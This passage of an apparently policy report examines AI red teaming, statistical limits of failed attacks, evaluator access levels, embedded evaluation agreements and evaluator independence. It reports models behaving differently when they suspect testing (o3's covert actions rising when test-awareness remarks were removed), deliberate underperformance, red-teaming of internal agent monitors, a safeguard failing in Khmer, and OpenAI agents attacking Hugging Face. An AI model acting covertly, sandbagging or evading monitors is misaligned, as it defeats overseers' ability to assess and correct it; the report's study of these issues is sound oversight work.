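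Contestants found it fairly hard to make the chatbots break their own rules but easy to make them produce errors. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* gives success rates of 76% for faulty mathematics, 61% for false geography and 45% for false legal information. These rates are shares of the 2,702 attempts that contestants submitted for judging, and people presumably submitted the attempts they thought had worked, so they do not measure how often the models make such errors in ordinary use.

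Singapore's exercise was smaller and more focused. Its digital regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), ran it with Humane Intelligence in late 2024 to look for social stereotypes. Beforehand, the organisers held workshops to identify the three most worrying kinds of bias in each of nine countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* recommends consulting local people on the threshold for a "harmful" answer, so that it fits each country's expectations.

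According to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*, more than 50 experts in culture, languages and AI tested Aya, Claude, Llama and SEA-LION in person. They found over 1,000 prompts, in English and regional languages, that produced stereotypes. More than 300 people then took part online over 12 days in December (IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge*). The in-person experts found up to 20 such prompts each, so they cannot have had to search very hard. But as at DEF CON, the count does not show how often these stereotypes appear in normal use.

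Singapore held another challenge in 2026, where experts from 14 countries looked at security as well as culture. In one comparison, a safeguard held for over an hour in English but failed immediately in Khmer, according to IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026). IMDA suggests that the model may have had less Khmer training data. Although this is only one comparison, it suggests that English-speaking specialists testing for weapons risks could miss a weakness that any attacker with a second language might find. GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* quotes an IMDA official's warning that safeguards which seem robust in English "can quietly fail" when users switch languages.

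It is hard to show that either tradition's public exercises changed a standard. The White House had supported the DEF CON event, but the executive order does not mention it. NIST's passage on red teaming doesn't name any exercise either. NIST does describe a type of red teaming in which members of the public receive instructions and tasks, and says this can work better with large groups. That sounds a lot like the DEF CON event, but NIST could have described the same method without drawing on it.

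Singapore offers a more promising link. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) presents the exercise as support for the international network of safety institutes and its testing work. InDiplomacy (2026) reported in April that Singapore had also proposed ISO/IEC 42119-8, a standard on benchmarking and red teaming for generative AI. ISO lists a working draft that builds on 42119-7. IMDA co-organised the committee's April meeting, so it had an obvious way to pass lessons from its exercises to the drafters. It will be easier to judge whether it did so once the text is public. A requirement to test in several languages, for example, would suggest that it did.

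### What a red team can prove

A successful attack proves that a particular version of a system can fail in a particular way, but failing to find one proves much less, even after many attempts.

Suppose a red team makes 300 attempts to get past a safeguard and all of them fail. If each attempt has the same chance of success, p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 300 failures in a row is (1 − p)^300. Statisticians usually look for the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

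(1 − p)^300 = 0.05

The 95% upper bound on the success rate, p, is about 1%. Any higher rate would probably have produced at least one success. Dividing three by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.

A rate of 1% would allow 1,000 successes in 100,000 attempts, and a popular model may receive 100,000 requests in minutes. To bring the upper bound down to one success in 100,000 attempts, the team would need about 300,000 attempts without a success.

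Even this weak guarantee depends on assumptions that a determined attacker breaks. Attackers learn from their failures, so a later attempt may be much more likely to succeed than the first. They also look for unusual requests, which may have little in common with the ones the red team tried. Once an attacker finds a request that works, they can repeat it or share it with others.

For example, suppose only one possible request in a million gets past a safeguard. A team trying 300 requests at random would have a 99.97% chance of finding none that work. The team's upper bound of 1% would be correct for random requests, though far above the true rate. But an attacker who found a request that works could succeed almost every time by reusing it. The model's safety depends on whether anyone can find such a request, which the team's random test does not measure.

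Larger exercises with prizes come closer to the behaviour of persistent attackers. Gray Swan (2025) ran a month-long public contest with the UK AI Security Institute to test AI agents. Participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, covering 44 kinds of harmful behaviour, and succeeded 62,000 times (about 3.4%). Spread evenly, that is about 1,860 attempts for each behaviour on each model, roughly six times as many as in the 300-attempt example. The 3.4% is an average across participants and models of varying strength, so it does not estimate how often a skilled attacker would succeed.

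A standard should therefore treat a successful attack as firm evidence of a weakness, while recognising that a lack of successful attacks reflects only one team's effort. The EU Code partly does this. It requires a safety margin that accounts for safeguards being "circumvented, deactivated, or subverted", so a company shouldn't assume that a safeguard is secure because its own testers failed to break it. But the Code does not set the size of the margin.

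### Is red teaming security theatre?

Feffer and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, ask whether red teaming is concrete enough to build regulation around, or "better suited to rallying than to rule-making". They compared public accounts of real exercises and surveyed the research literature. The exercises differed in their purpose, what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what happened to the results. Feffer and colleagues accept that red teaming can be valuable, but conclude that presenting it as an answer to every risk comes close to security theatre, meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them much.

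Most of the exercises took place at private companies, and Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that these companies may use other methods they do not disclose. Their study is therefore better evidence about what outsiders can check than about how careful companies are. What outsiders can check is very important for a rule, because a regulator cannot enforce a duty to red-team if it cannot tell a serious exercise from a superficial one.

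Critics also object to exercises that a company runs itself. An in-house team may look mainly for the harms on its employer's list, and may lack people who would notice others. Public exercises partly address this problem, but they are unsuitable for some of the most serious risks. For example, it would be unsafe to ask a large group of strangers to try to get a model's help with biological weapons.

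Red teams do find real problems, which is the best reply to the charge of theatre. The UK institute's tests of GPT-5, for example, found more than a dozen weaknesses relevant to biological weapons and led to fixes. This supports testing by specialists who have a clear aim and the developer's attention, but it does not justify a clause that requires red teaming without specifying any of these conditions.

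Defenders can also reply that exercises are becoming less vague. At DEF CON in 2024, participants used the UK institute's Inspect software to report flaws in one model, rather than submitting single prompts that caused trouble in many models, as before (CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming*, 2024). A flaw counted only if the model card, a document describing what a model should and should not do, did not cover it (CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*). This gives judges a standard to apply and rewards developers for honest documentation. But it would be a poor rule for severe risks, because a developer could admit a danger in the model card and leave it in place.

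Red teaming can also supplement other tests. A NIST (2025) pilot combined it with ordinary model tests and field tests, in which people use a system under more realistic conditions. Field tests can help estimate how often a problem affects normal users, which red teaming does poorly.

NIST cites the paper by Feffer and colleagues in its official guidance, AI 600-1. They wrote it at Carnegie Mellon University, which held a workshop in February 2024 to help NIST with its guidelines, as described in the university's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). This is better evidence of contact with the drafters than we have for the DEF CON event. NIST's cautious wording, such as its advice to analyse results before acting on them, is consistent with the paper's criticism, although the profile still sets no minimum requirements for a red-teaming exercise.

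The criticism that red teaming is theatre is fair when a rule requires companies to "conduct red teaming" without further detail, or when a company mentions an exercise without giving its scope and effort. It is much weaker for rules like those in the EU Code, which tie adversarial testing to a named risk and to the decision on whether to release a model.

### Legal protection and flaw disclosure

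Outsiders who attack a model without an invitation may break the company's terms of use or, in some cases, computer-crime law, and the company may close their accounts. The protections developed for good-faith computer security research may not cover someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, because bias is not a security flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law argues that legal protections may need to expand as the meaning of red teaming does. The Hacking Policy Council, a group of industry experts that wants a better legal environment for good-faith research, made AI testing and red teaming the focus of its comments to NIST on the 2023 order.

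NIST cannot change criminal law, but a developer can offer a safe harbour, which is a promise not to punish testers who follow certain rules. The EU Code, by Samwald and colleagues, contains one that bars signatories from "legal or technical retaliation" against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. Technical retaliation would presumably include closing an evaluator's account.

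The evaluators must meet five conditions. They may not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission, unlawfully access confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. These limits are reasonable, and a careful tester should be able to meet them.

This safe harbour has limited coverage. It appears in the rules on monitoring models after release, under which companies choose evaluators by published criteria, so a researcher whom no company has chosen may not be protected. It also binds only signatories, and the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) does not include Meta or the large Chinese developers. Nor does a company's promise stop a prosecutor or another company from taking action. A law protecting good-faith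 testing of any widely available model would solve more of the problem, provided it kept conditions like the Code's.

Testers also need a safe way to report what they find. In coordinated disclosure, a practice from computer security, the finder tells the company privately, gives it time to fix the flaw and then publishes. The Code normally lets a company delay publication for at most 30 business days after it learns of the findings, but allows longer in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

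This procedure works less well for AI models than for ordinary software, partly because a software bug can often be fixed completely, while a developer may only be able to make a model's bad behaviour rarer. The same weakness may also affect models from several companies, and the Code's disclosure clause does not require a company that receives a report to warn the others. The US AI Safety Institute's draft guidelines advised developers to share misuse reports with each other, and the near-miss reporting agency that Apollo proposed could also have passed on warnings. Without such an arrangement, each tester has to work out which companies to tell, and an attacker may be the first to find the flaw in a model whose developer was never warned.

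## Access and the right to publish

Evaluators can support only the claims their access lets them check and publish only the findings their contracts allow, which limits what a standard can usefully demand. For example, a regulator might want evidence that a model does not hide its abilities from testers. An evaluator that had seen only the model's answers could not provide this evidence, and one with much more access might have to omit the most important part from its report.

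### What each kind of access allows an evaluator to conclude

Black-box access, which covers only a model's inputs and outputs, can be enough to prove that the model can do something dangerous, because evaluators only have to get it to do so, but it is a poor basis for concluding that the model can't. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that the guardrails on a commercial version can hide the full extent of the model's abilities, and that request limits may leave testers with too few answers for a statistically meaningful result. Testers who have to wait for the commercial version also cannot influence the decision to release it.

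When evaluators test a version of a model without safeguards, they can rule out refusal as the reason it fails a task. If they also have the version with safeguards, they can measure how well those safeguards work. But prompting might still miss an ability that further training would bring out. METR's early test of GPT-4 could not support "a reliable judgment" of its risky abilities because METR had neither fine-tuning access nor the final model, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*.

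Reasoning traces are the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. Charnock and colleagues note that they can help evaluators tell a refusal or a deliberately poor performance from a real lack of ability. A model that works out the right answer in its trace and then gives a wrong one is clearly capable of solving the problem. However, the traces contain only what the model writes down.

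Evaluators can have different degrees of access to a model's internals. Grey-box access includes log-probabilities, which show how likely the model is to produce each possible next word. An evaluator who can see that a forbidden answer has a 1% chance doesn't need to ask the question hundreds of times to discover it. White-box access also includes fine-tuning, gradients (which show how small changes would affect the output) and activations (the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer). Activations may contain signs of a goal or suspicion that don't appear in the model's output, although evaluators may misinterpret them.

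Evaluators can use documents and staff interviews to support claims about the developer. In early 2026 Anthropic argued that there was very little catastrophic risk from its models automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the models had saturated most of Anthropic's relevant tests, so the company relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff. METR saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) could then say publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion, which it could not have learned by prompting the model. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted drafts of that report, so METR could see what other readers would not.

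Evaluators can also test a company's internal safeguards if they have access to them. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which testers spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. In both exercises, testers found new vulnerabilities that nobody could have found by testing the models that customers use.

Outside assessors can evaluate some important claims without access to the model. *Review of the CB risk determination*, which examines Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risk from Claude Mythos 5.1, says that an outside assessor could draw public conclusions if it had all the non-public data behind the assessment and answers to its follow-up questions. These conditions are modest, but the assessor would still have to trust the company to hand over everything relevant and answer honestly.

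### "Appropriate" access under the EU Code

The EU Code requires signatories to give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model, information about it and time to test it. "Appropriate" may mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or something "more innovative", but the Code does not specify which methods fall into each category. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's protocol, calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess what the evaluator is testing. That sensibly ties access to the purpose of the test, but a developer and an evaluator could still disagree about what is sufficient.

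Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, AL1 to AL3, and believe that each corresponds to one of the Code's headings.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Heading in the Code | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | Best practice | A minor update, or a new model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | State of the art | A significant jump in ability |
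| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | More innovative | A step-change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

A shared scale would make vague claims about access easier to challenge. A company that said it had given evaluators "early access" would have to say whether this meant a chat window or the model's internals, and how long the access lasted. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with the Code's usual 20 business days.

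The main difficulty is deciding which level of access applies. The proposal bases this partly on how much more capable a new model is, which the developer normally has to judge before outsiders see the model. A developer that underestimated its model would therefore give evaluators the least access when it most needed their help. It would be safer to base the level on the claim the developer wants to make. For instance, if it wants to claim that a model lacks an ability, evaluators should at least have a version without safeguards, even for a minor update.

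### Apollo's case for white-box access

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the AI auditing institute AVERI, bases its argument on evaluation awareness, which is models' ability to recognise tests. Apollo thinks evaluators should now assume that this ability always affects black-box results.

In an experiment with OpenAI's model o3, covert actions were less common when the model's reasoning mentioned being tested. When researchers removed such remarks from the reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such remarks and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. An outside evaluator with ordinary black-box access could not have run this experiment, because it requires the ability to edit a model's reasoning.

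Apollo also cites Anthropic's work on Mythos Preview. The model's output stated a suspicion that it was in a test in 0.8% of cases, but Anthropic found signs of unstated suspicion in 6.5% by using tools that read the model's activations. With another technique, which translates activations into words, Anthropic found signs of awareness 16% of the time where a model had not mentioned it. These figures depend heavily on the tool, so they are better evidence that unstated awareness exists than of how common it is. They are still a reason not to rely on reasoning traces alone.

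Apollo wants evaluators to have access to at least raw reasoning traces, fine-tuning, model versions with fewer safeguards, relevant tools and activations. If a developer can suppress a model's awareness of tests, Apollo says outside evaluators should be able to do the equivalent. It suggests that official guidelines could define this as "state of the art" access under the EU Code. Charnock and colleagues count only grey-box access as state of the art, and treat white-box access as more innovative. The two proposals came out four months apart and disagree, so a regulator would find it hard to tell from the literature what "state of the art" requires.

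Apollo also proposes "access parity", under which outside evaluators would get access equivalent to what a developer's own staff used for an evaluation, unless the developer can show that they don't need it. Under the Code, internal evaluators are already expected to have reasoning traces, activations and gradients where appropriate. A parity rule has the advantage of adapting to changes in developers' methods without anyone having to update a list of required access. But a developer could reduce the access it owes outsiders by testing less itself, so the rule would need to set a minimum level of access.

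Apollo sells this kind of evaluation and would benefit from a rule requiring it. Its argument also applies only to loss of control, where a model's hidden aims matter. Testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may depend far more on good elicitation and access to a version without safeguards than on access to activations.

### The security objection

Developers worry that deeper access will expose their secrets, a concern Charnock and colleagues take seriously. Log-probabilities can reveal a model's size and architecture, and knowledge of its safety filters would help an attacker get past them. A dishonest evaluator could also use a model without safeguards for a cyberattack, and an evaluator that works for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another.

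Attackers can target evaluators too. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen a key that gave it access to public models and had later probed its systems. METR believes they did not reach sensitive information, but an evaluator that held an unreleased model's weights would be a much more attractive target.

Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators rarely need to hold copies of sensitive material. A developer can let them run white-box tests through a controlled interface while the weights stay on its own servers. It can also give them temporary accounts, log what they do and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised reading room. Banks and drug companies use similar controls with their inspectors. These controls add work for the developer's staff, though a standard procedure would save both sides from negotiating each evaluation from scratch. Apollo also proposes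 isolated testing environments, but leaves the technical details to researchers.

AVERI has since helped to show that a developer can allow an independent test without giving up secrecy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a test of Google's Gemini in which AVERI's encrypted questions and the model's encrypted weights went into a secure enclave, a protected area of hardware that ran only code both parties had approved. Google never saw the questions, and AVERI never saw the weights. AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers. But AVERI examined only the model's answers, so the test does not show that an enclave can support the white-box work Apollo wants. Google received a confidential report and nobody published a safety score, so the public did not learn from the test how safe the model was.

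### Who controls the report

In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei said external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* in The Indian Express. One of these people said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October.

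Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports, only to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could say if it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen an existing contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Since almost everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential, a clause like that could cover most of its evidence.

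The negotiators discussed two measures that would protect trade secrets. The first would have company staff observe evaluators while they work, which could discourage employees from speaking frankly. The second would stop anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time, which would be a serious burden in a field with so few experts.

METR published its proposed terms on 14 October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement. Reuters reported that METR asked for private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and access limits. METR also wrote that evaluators of unreleased models should "ideally have codebase and infrastructure access comparable to what an employee studying similar questions" would have, as quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The AI Evaluator Forum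 makes similar demands in an open letter and also asks for protection from retaliation.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why evaluators wanted these terms in writing. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. The evaluators also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing.

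They admitted that their drafting and redaction decisions were also influenced by a concern that other developers might not invite outsiders in after a serious incident if the report was too uncomfortable for OpenAI. No contract clause can remove this pressure while access is voluntary. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on developers for access. Rumman Chowdhury told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

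A standard that guaranteed access to complete records would still achieve little if it allowed evaluators only two days to study them. The investigators had so much material that they had AI agents do much of the analysis. According to Mother Jones, Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three investigators, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details.

### The 2026 agreements

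Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's with Apollo are the clearest precedents for a rule on embedded evaluation. Anthropic has three tiers of access. In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need the company's approval to publish. In the second, they get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly challenge. METR is in the third, which gives it access close to an employee's and publication rights similar to those in the second.

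Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages staff to share information with the METR team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company generally tries to share details of a model's architecture if the stakes justify it and someone at the company approves. In return, the team does not share its work with other METR researchers, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

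OpenAI's agreement with Apollo covers four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting human control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. These terms come from Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes, and from Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026).

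| Term | Anthropic and METR (third tier) | OpenAI and Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk levels, incidents and company practices | The four claims, for agreed models, periods and questions |
| Duration | Reuters gives no end date | Four months, with two reports |
| What the company may withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material and, in general, model architecture | Information whose release is technically infeasible, a security risk or a threat to intellectual property |
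| Staff | Encouraged to share information freely | Those OpenAI has approved |
| Redaction | Narrow categories fixed in advance | Confidential information, including evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Veto over conclusions | None | None, but Apollo cannot publish what staff say without confirmation |
| Right to disclose limits | Can publicly question redactions without revealing the content | Can explain how redactions and refusals affect its conclusions |

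The rule on staff interviews could greatly affect what Apollo can publish. Suppose an engineer told Apollo that a monitoring system had failed for a week. Apollo could publish this only if OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo could establish it independently, for example from logs. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could disclose the refusal and explain how this limited its own conclusions. OpenAI has a reasonable interest in stopping rumours from appearing as findings, but readers would learn only that OpenAI had refused to confirm something, and might not be able to tell whether it was serious.

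OpenAI's other agreements are narrower or less clear. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that OpenAI's own tests may have missed. Within that run, METR can set its own priorities and sample saved versions of the model, records of the model's behaviour and monitoring data. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to let METR assess the systems meant to catch such behaviour.

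After reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests, Transluce plans to study in 2027 how the company uses the results to decide on releases. The second stage is more directly relevant to standards, because even an excellent test has little value if nobody acts on the results. Transluce has access only to models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. thezvi thinks this looks much like contract work. It may make OpenAI's models safer, but it should not count as an independent assessment under a standard.

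Anthropic's first tier raises a similar problem. SecureBio is in this tier while reviewing the chemical and biological section of Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic will consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards. A trial period for new evaluators is understandable, but when a company can block publication, readers of a favourable review do not know whether the company also blocked an unfavourable one. A standard that merely counted external reviews would give a first-tier review the same credit as a third-tier one.

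The two most detailed agreements have similar written terms on publication. Under both, the company can remove some evidence but cannot veto the evaluator's overall conclusions, and the evaluator can disclose any removal. A standard could adopt these terms now while asking little more of either company than it has already accepted. Agreeing on scope and staff access would be harder, where Anthropic has given METR far more than OpenAI has given anyone.

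### OpenAI's September pledge

Sam Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to OpenAI's systems. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the November agreements are very narrow in scope and that only two of the four evaluators seem able to talk to employees (WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). None of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. She says conversations with staff help evaluators find their blind spots.

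OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Evaluators can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's assurance work, says evaluators have "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This access includes unreleased models and training data, which is far more than most evaluators had a year earlier.

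But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be "less expansive" than the one METR had proposed in October, as Mother Jones points out. An employee also would not normally need permission for each conversation with a colleague. The criticism is therefore right about the pledge, even if the assessments prove valuable. thezvi largely agrees. He welcomes the choice of evaluators and accepts that the agreements may satisfy the White House Accord, which OpenAI cites, but notes that the company did not mention Altman's earlier, stronger promise.

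This happened partly because no standard gives "employee-like access" an agreed meaning, so Altman could promise it without committing OpenAI to any particular level of access. A definition would need to cover at least internal messages, unapproved conversations with staff, and code.

### METR's November report and the cost of redaction

On 5 November METR published a report on how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR's staff had worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, with access to data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with researchers (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026).

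METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The figure was 1.9 on Anthropic's own index of benchmark results (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

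Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR found most useful for its conclusions. Readers can see the estimate but can do little to check it. For example, the 1.9 figure depends partly on scores for unreleased models that METR identifies only by codenames such as "Model 3", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*.

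The missing evidence matters because the estimates range from 1.3 to three times the earlier pace, which means Anthropic would make between about 16 months and three years of progress in a year. Readers cannot test whether the true figure is near either end. METR concedes that the evidence allows several interpretations and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to combine it. The public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement more than METR considers ideal.

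Redaction makes forecasts even harder to check. METR saw no evidence of major bottlenecks that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but said its understanding of the question had changed several times and that it was not confident in the answer. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those bottlenecks. The public therefore has a tentative conclusion, but almost none of the reasoning behind it, on the question that matters most for how soon AI might improve itself without people.

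The redactions also make it harder to apply Anthropic's threshold for accelerating research, which in February meant two years of AI progress in one year. Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, from her reading of the report and the policy, the company seemed to have already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". The central estimate is about two, with a range on both sides, so the judgement is close and outsiders would need the missing evidence to dispute it properly.

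Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but said the details are commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. The second reason is strong, because publishing the causes of the acceleration could add to the danger METR was investigating. But it is also very convenient for a company that wants to protect its lead, and outsiders cannot tell how much of the missing text was removed for each reason.

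Even so, the public learned things from the report that it would not otherwise have known. METR could compare the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with the private one, and said that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR was also free to say that the missing evidence mattered. In May, by contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* had stated that, except where noted, none of the four participating companies had redacted anything important to the report's conclusions. A standard could require a statement like this in every external assessment with almost no extra work.

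McCandlish says the November report was separate from the embedded programme, in which Anthropic can redact only narrow categories fixed in advance. Those limits should help, but Anthropic regards details of training and computing power as trade secrets, so a future report on the same subject could have many of the same gaps. McCaslin and colleagues proposed a remedy for hazardous test details that could also help here. A government institute could read what the company had withheld and say publicly whether the evaluator's interpretation was reasonable. Readers would still not see the evidence, but they would no longer depend on one organisation's judgement of it.

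## Independence and competence

An evaluator with excellent access and a right to publish may still be lenient towards a developer that pays it, or may miss a danger because its staff do not know where to look. Standards therefore need rules for evaluators as well as developers. Evaluators have drafted many of these rules because they know the work best, but this also lets them set rules for the market in which they compete.

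### What independence consists of

An evaluator is independent to the extent that a developer cannot reward or punish it for its findings. The most obvious rewards are fees and equity, since an evaluator that owns shares in the developer loses money when a bad report lowers their value. A developer can also choose an evaluator it expects to be lenient, offer the prospect of repeat business, hire the evaluator's staff or control what the evaluator publishes. An evaluator can be free of some of these pressures but not others, so calling it "independent" means little without specifying which pressures it is free of.

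Brundage and colleagues propose safeguards against most of them. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships, and standard terms of engagement would make it harder for companies to shop around for a favourable auditor. People moving between companies and auditors would have to wait through a cooling-off period. A company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence the conclusions. Several contributors work at organisations that would have to follow these rules, including METR, Apollo and Transluce. Miles Brundage worked at OpenAI before he founded the auditing institute AVERI.

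### METR's money

METR does not accept payment for its risk assessments, including its investigation of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, according to its *Featured Research*. OpenAI therefore had no fee to withhold if it disliked the result. METR is funded mainly by donations, and announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. With that much money, it could lose any one developer's goodwill and still pay its staff.

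Developers let METR use their models without charge. Barnes, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, listed this among METR's conflicting incentives and added that several companies provided free access for research even when METR was not evaluating anything for them. A developer could withdraw access after a harsh report. METR could presumably pay to use public models, but it could not buy access to unreleased ones.

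METR has become stricter about donations. When Barnes wrote, it was open to money from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier company.

Critics such as David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, as reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. This answers the concern about payment but not about social and professional ties, which are much harder to measure. If those ties made METR lenient, its reviews of Anthropic should show it. But METR has said publicly that one Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its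 conclusion, and that the public version of another understated how fast the company was accelerating. These criticisms are fairly good evidence against simple favouritism, although they cannot rule out a subtler influence on which questions METR asks.

METR also has financial ties to governments. The UK AI Security Institute is among its donors, and the European AI Office pays it for technical advice on assessing loss-of-control risks. METR thus advises a regulator on how to judge companies whose models METR also tests. A company that received a bad assessment could reasonably question this arrangement, though it gives METR no obvious reason to be lenient.

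### How client payment bent the findings at Enron

The best-known case of a paid assessor failing the public is the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron. The energy company collapsed in December 2001 after years of hiding debts and overstating profits in accounts that Andersen had approved. In 2000 Enron had paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

Payment can bias findings even when nobody offers a bribe. At Andersen, Enron's auditor, a partner whose career depended on the account had a reason to give Enron the benefit of the doubt whenever the evidence was unclear. In early 2001 senior partners discussed whether to keep Enron as a client, noted that its fees might reach $100 million a year, and kept it. Enron's money also influenced who made the judgements. Soon after that decision, Enron complained about Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist who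 had objected to some of its accounting, and Andersen took him off Enron's affairs.

Enron's fees were less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm as a whole did not depend on them, but its Houston office and the partner in charge of the account did. Checking only whether an evaluator could survive without a client would therefore have missed this dependence.

Andersen's auditors also had something close to embedded access. Many of them worked in Enron's headquarters, and some of Enron's senior finance staff, including its chief accounting officer, had come from Andersen. This access gave the auditors plenty of information, but it probably made it harder for them to challenge people they saw every day.

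AI evaluators are in a weaker position than Andersen was in one respect: most AI developers can respond to a difficult evaluator by going without one. Enron could replace Andersen, but as a listed company it had to have an auditor.

### Accenture's two roles at Anthropic

Accenture's work for Anthropic raises the same concern about an assessor's other business. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (September 2026), Anthropic announced that Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building evaluation capacity over five years, an average of at least $200 million a year, so together they could easily outspend METR.

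Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work. Anthropic admits that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and says that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources.

The commercial partnership is older than the evaluation deal. In December 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a joint business group with Accenture, whose staff help other companies adopt AI. About 30,000 Accenture staff were to receive training on Anthropic's model Claude, and the two companies agreed to co-invest in a centre inside Accenture for designing products around it.

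Accenture therefore doesn't need shares in Anthropic to benefit when Claude sells well. If Faculty reported a serious danger in Claude, Accenture's consultants could lose business. Keeping Faculty separate from the consultants would help, but both would still belong to a company with an interest in Claude's reputation. Accenture's size doesn't remove this conflict of interest, for the same reason that Andersen's didn't.

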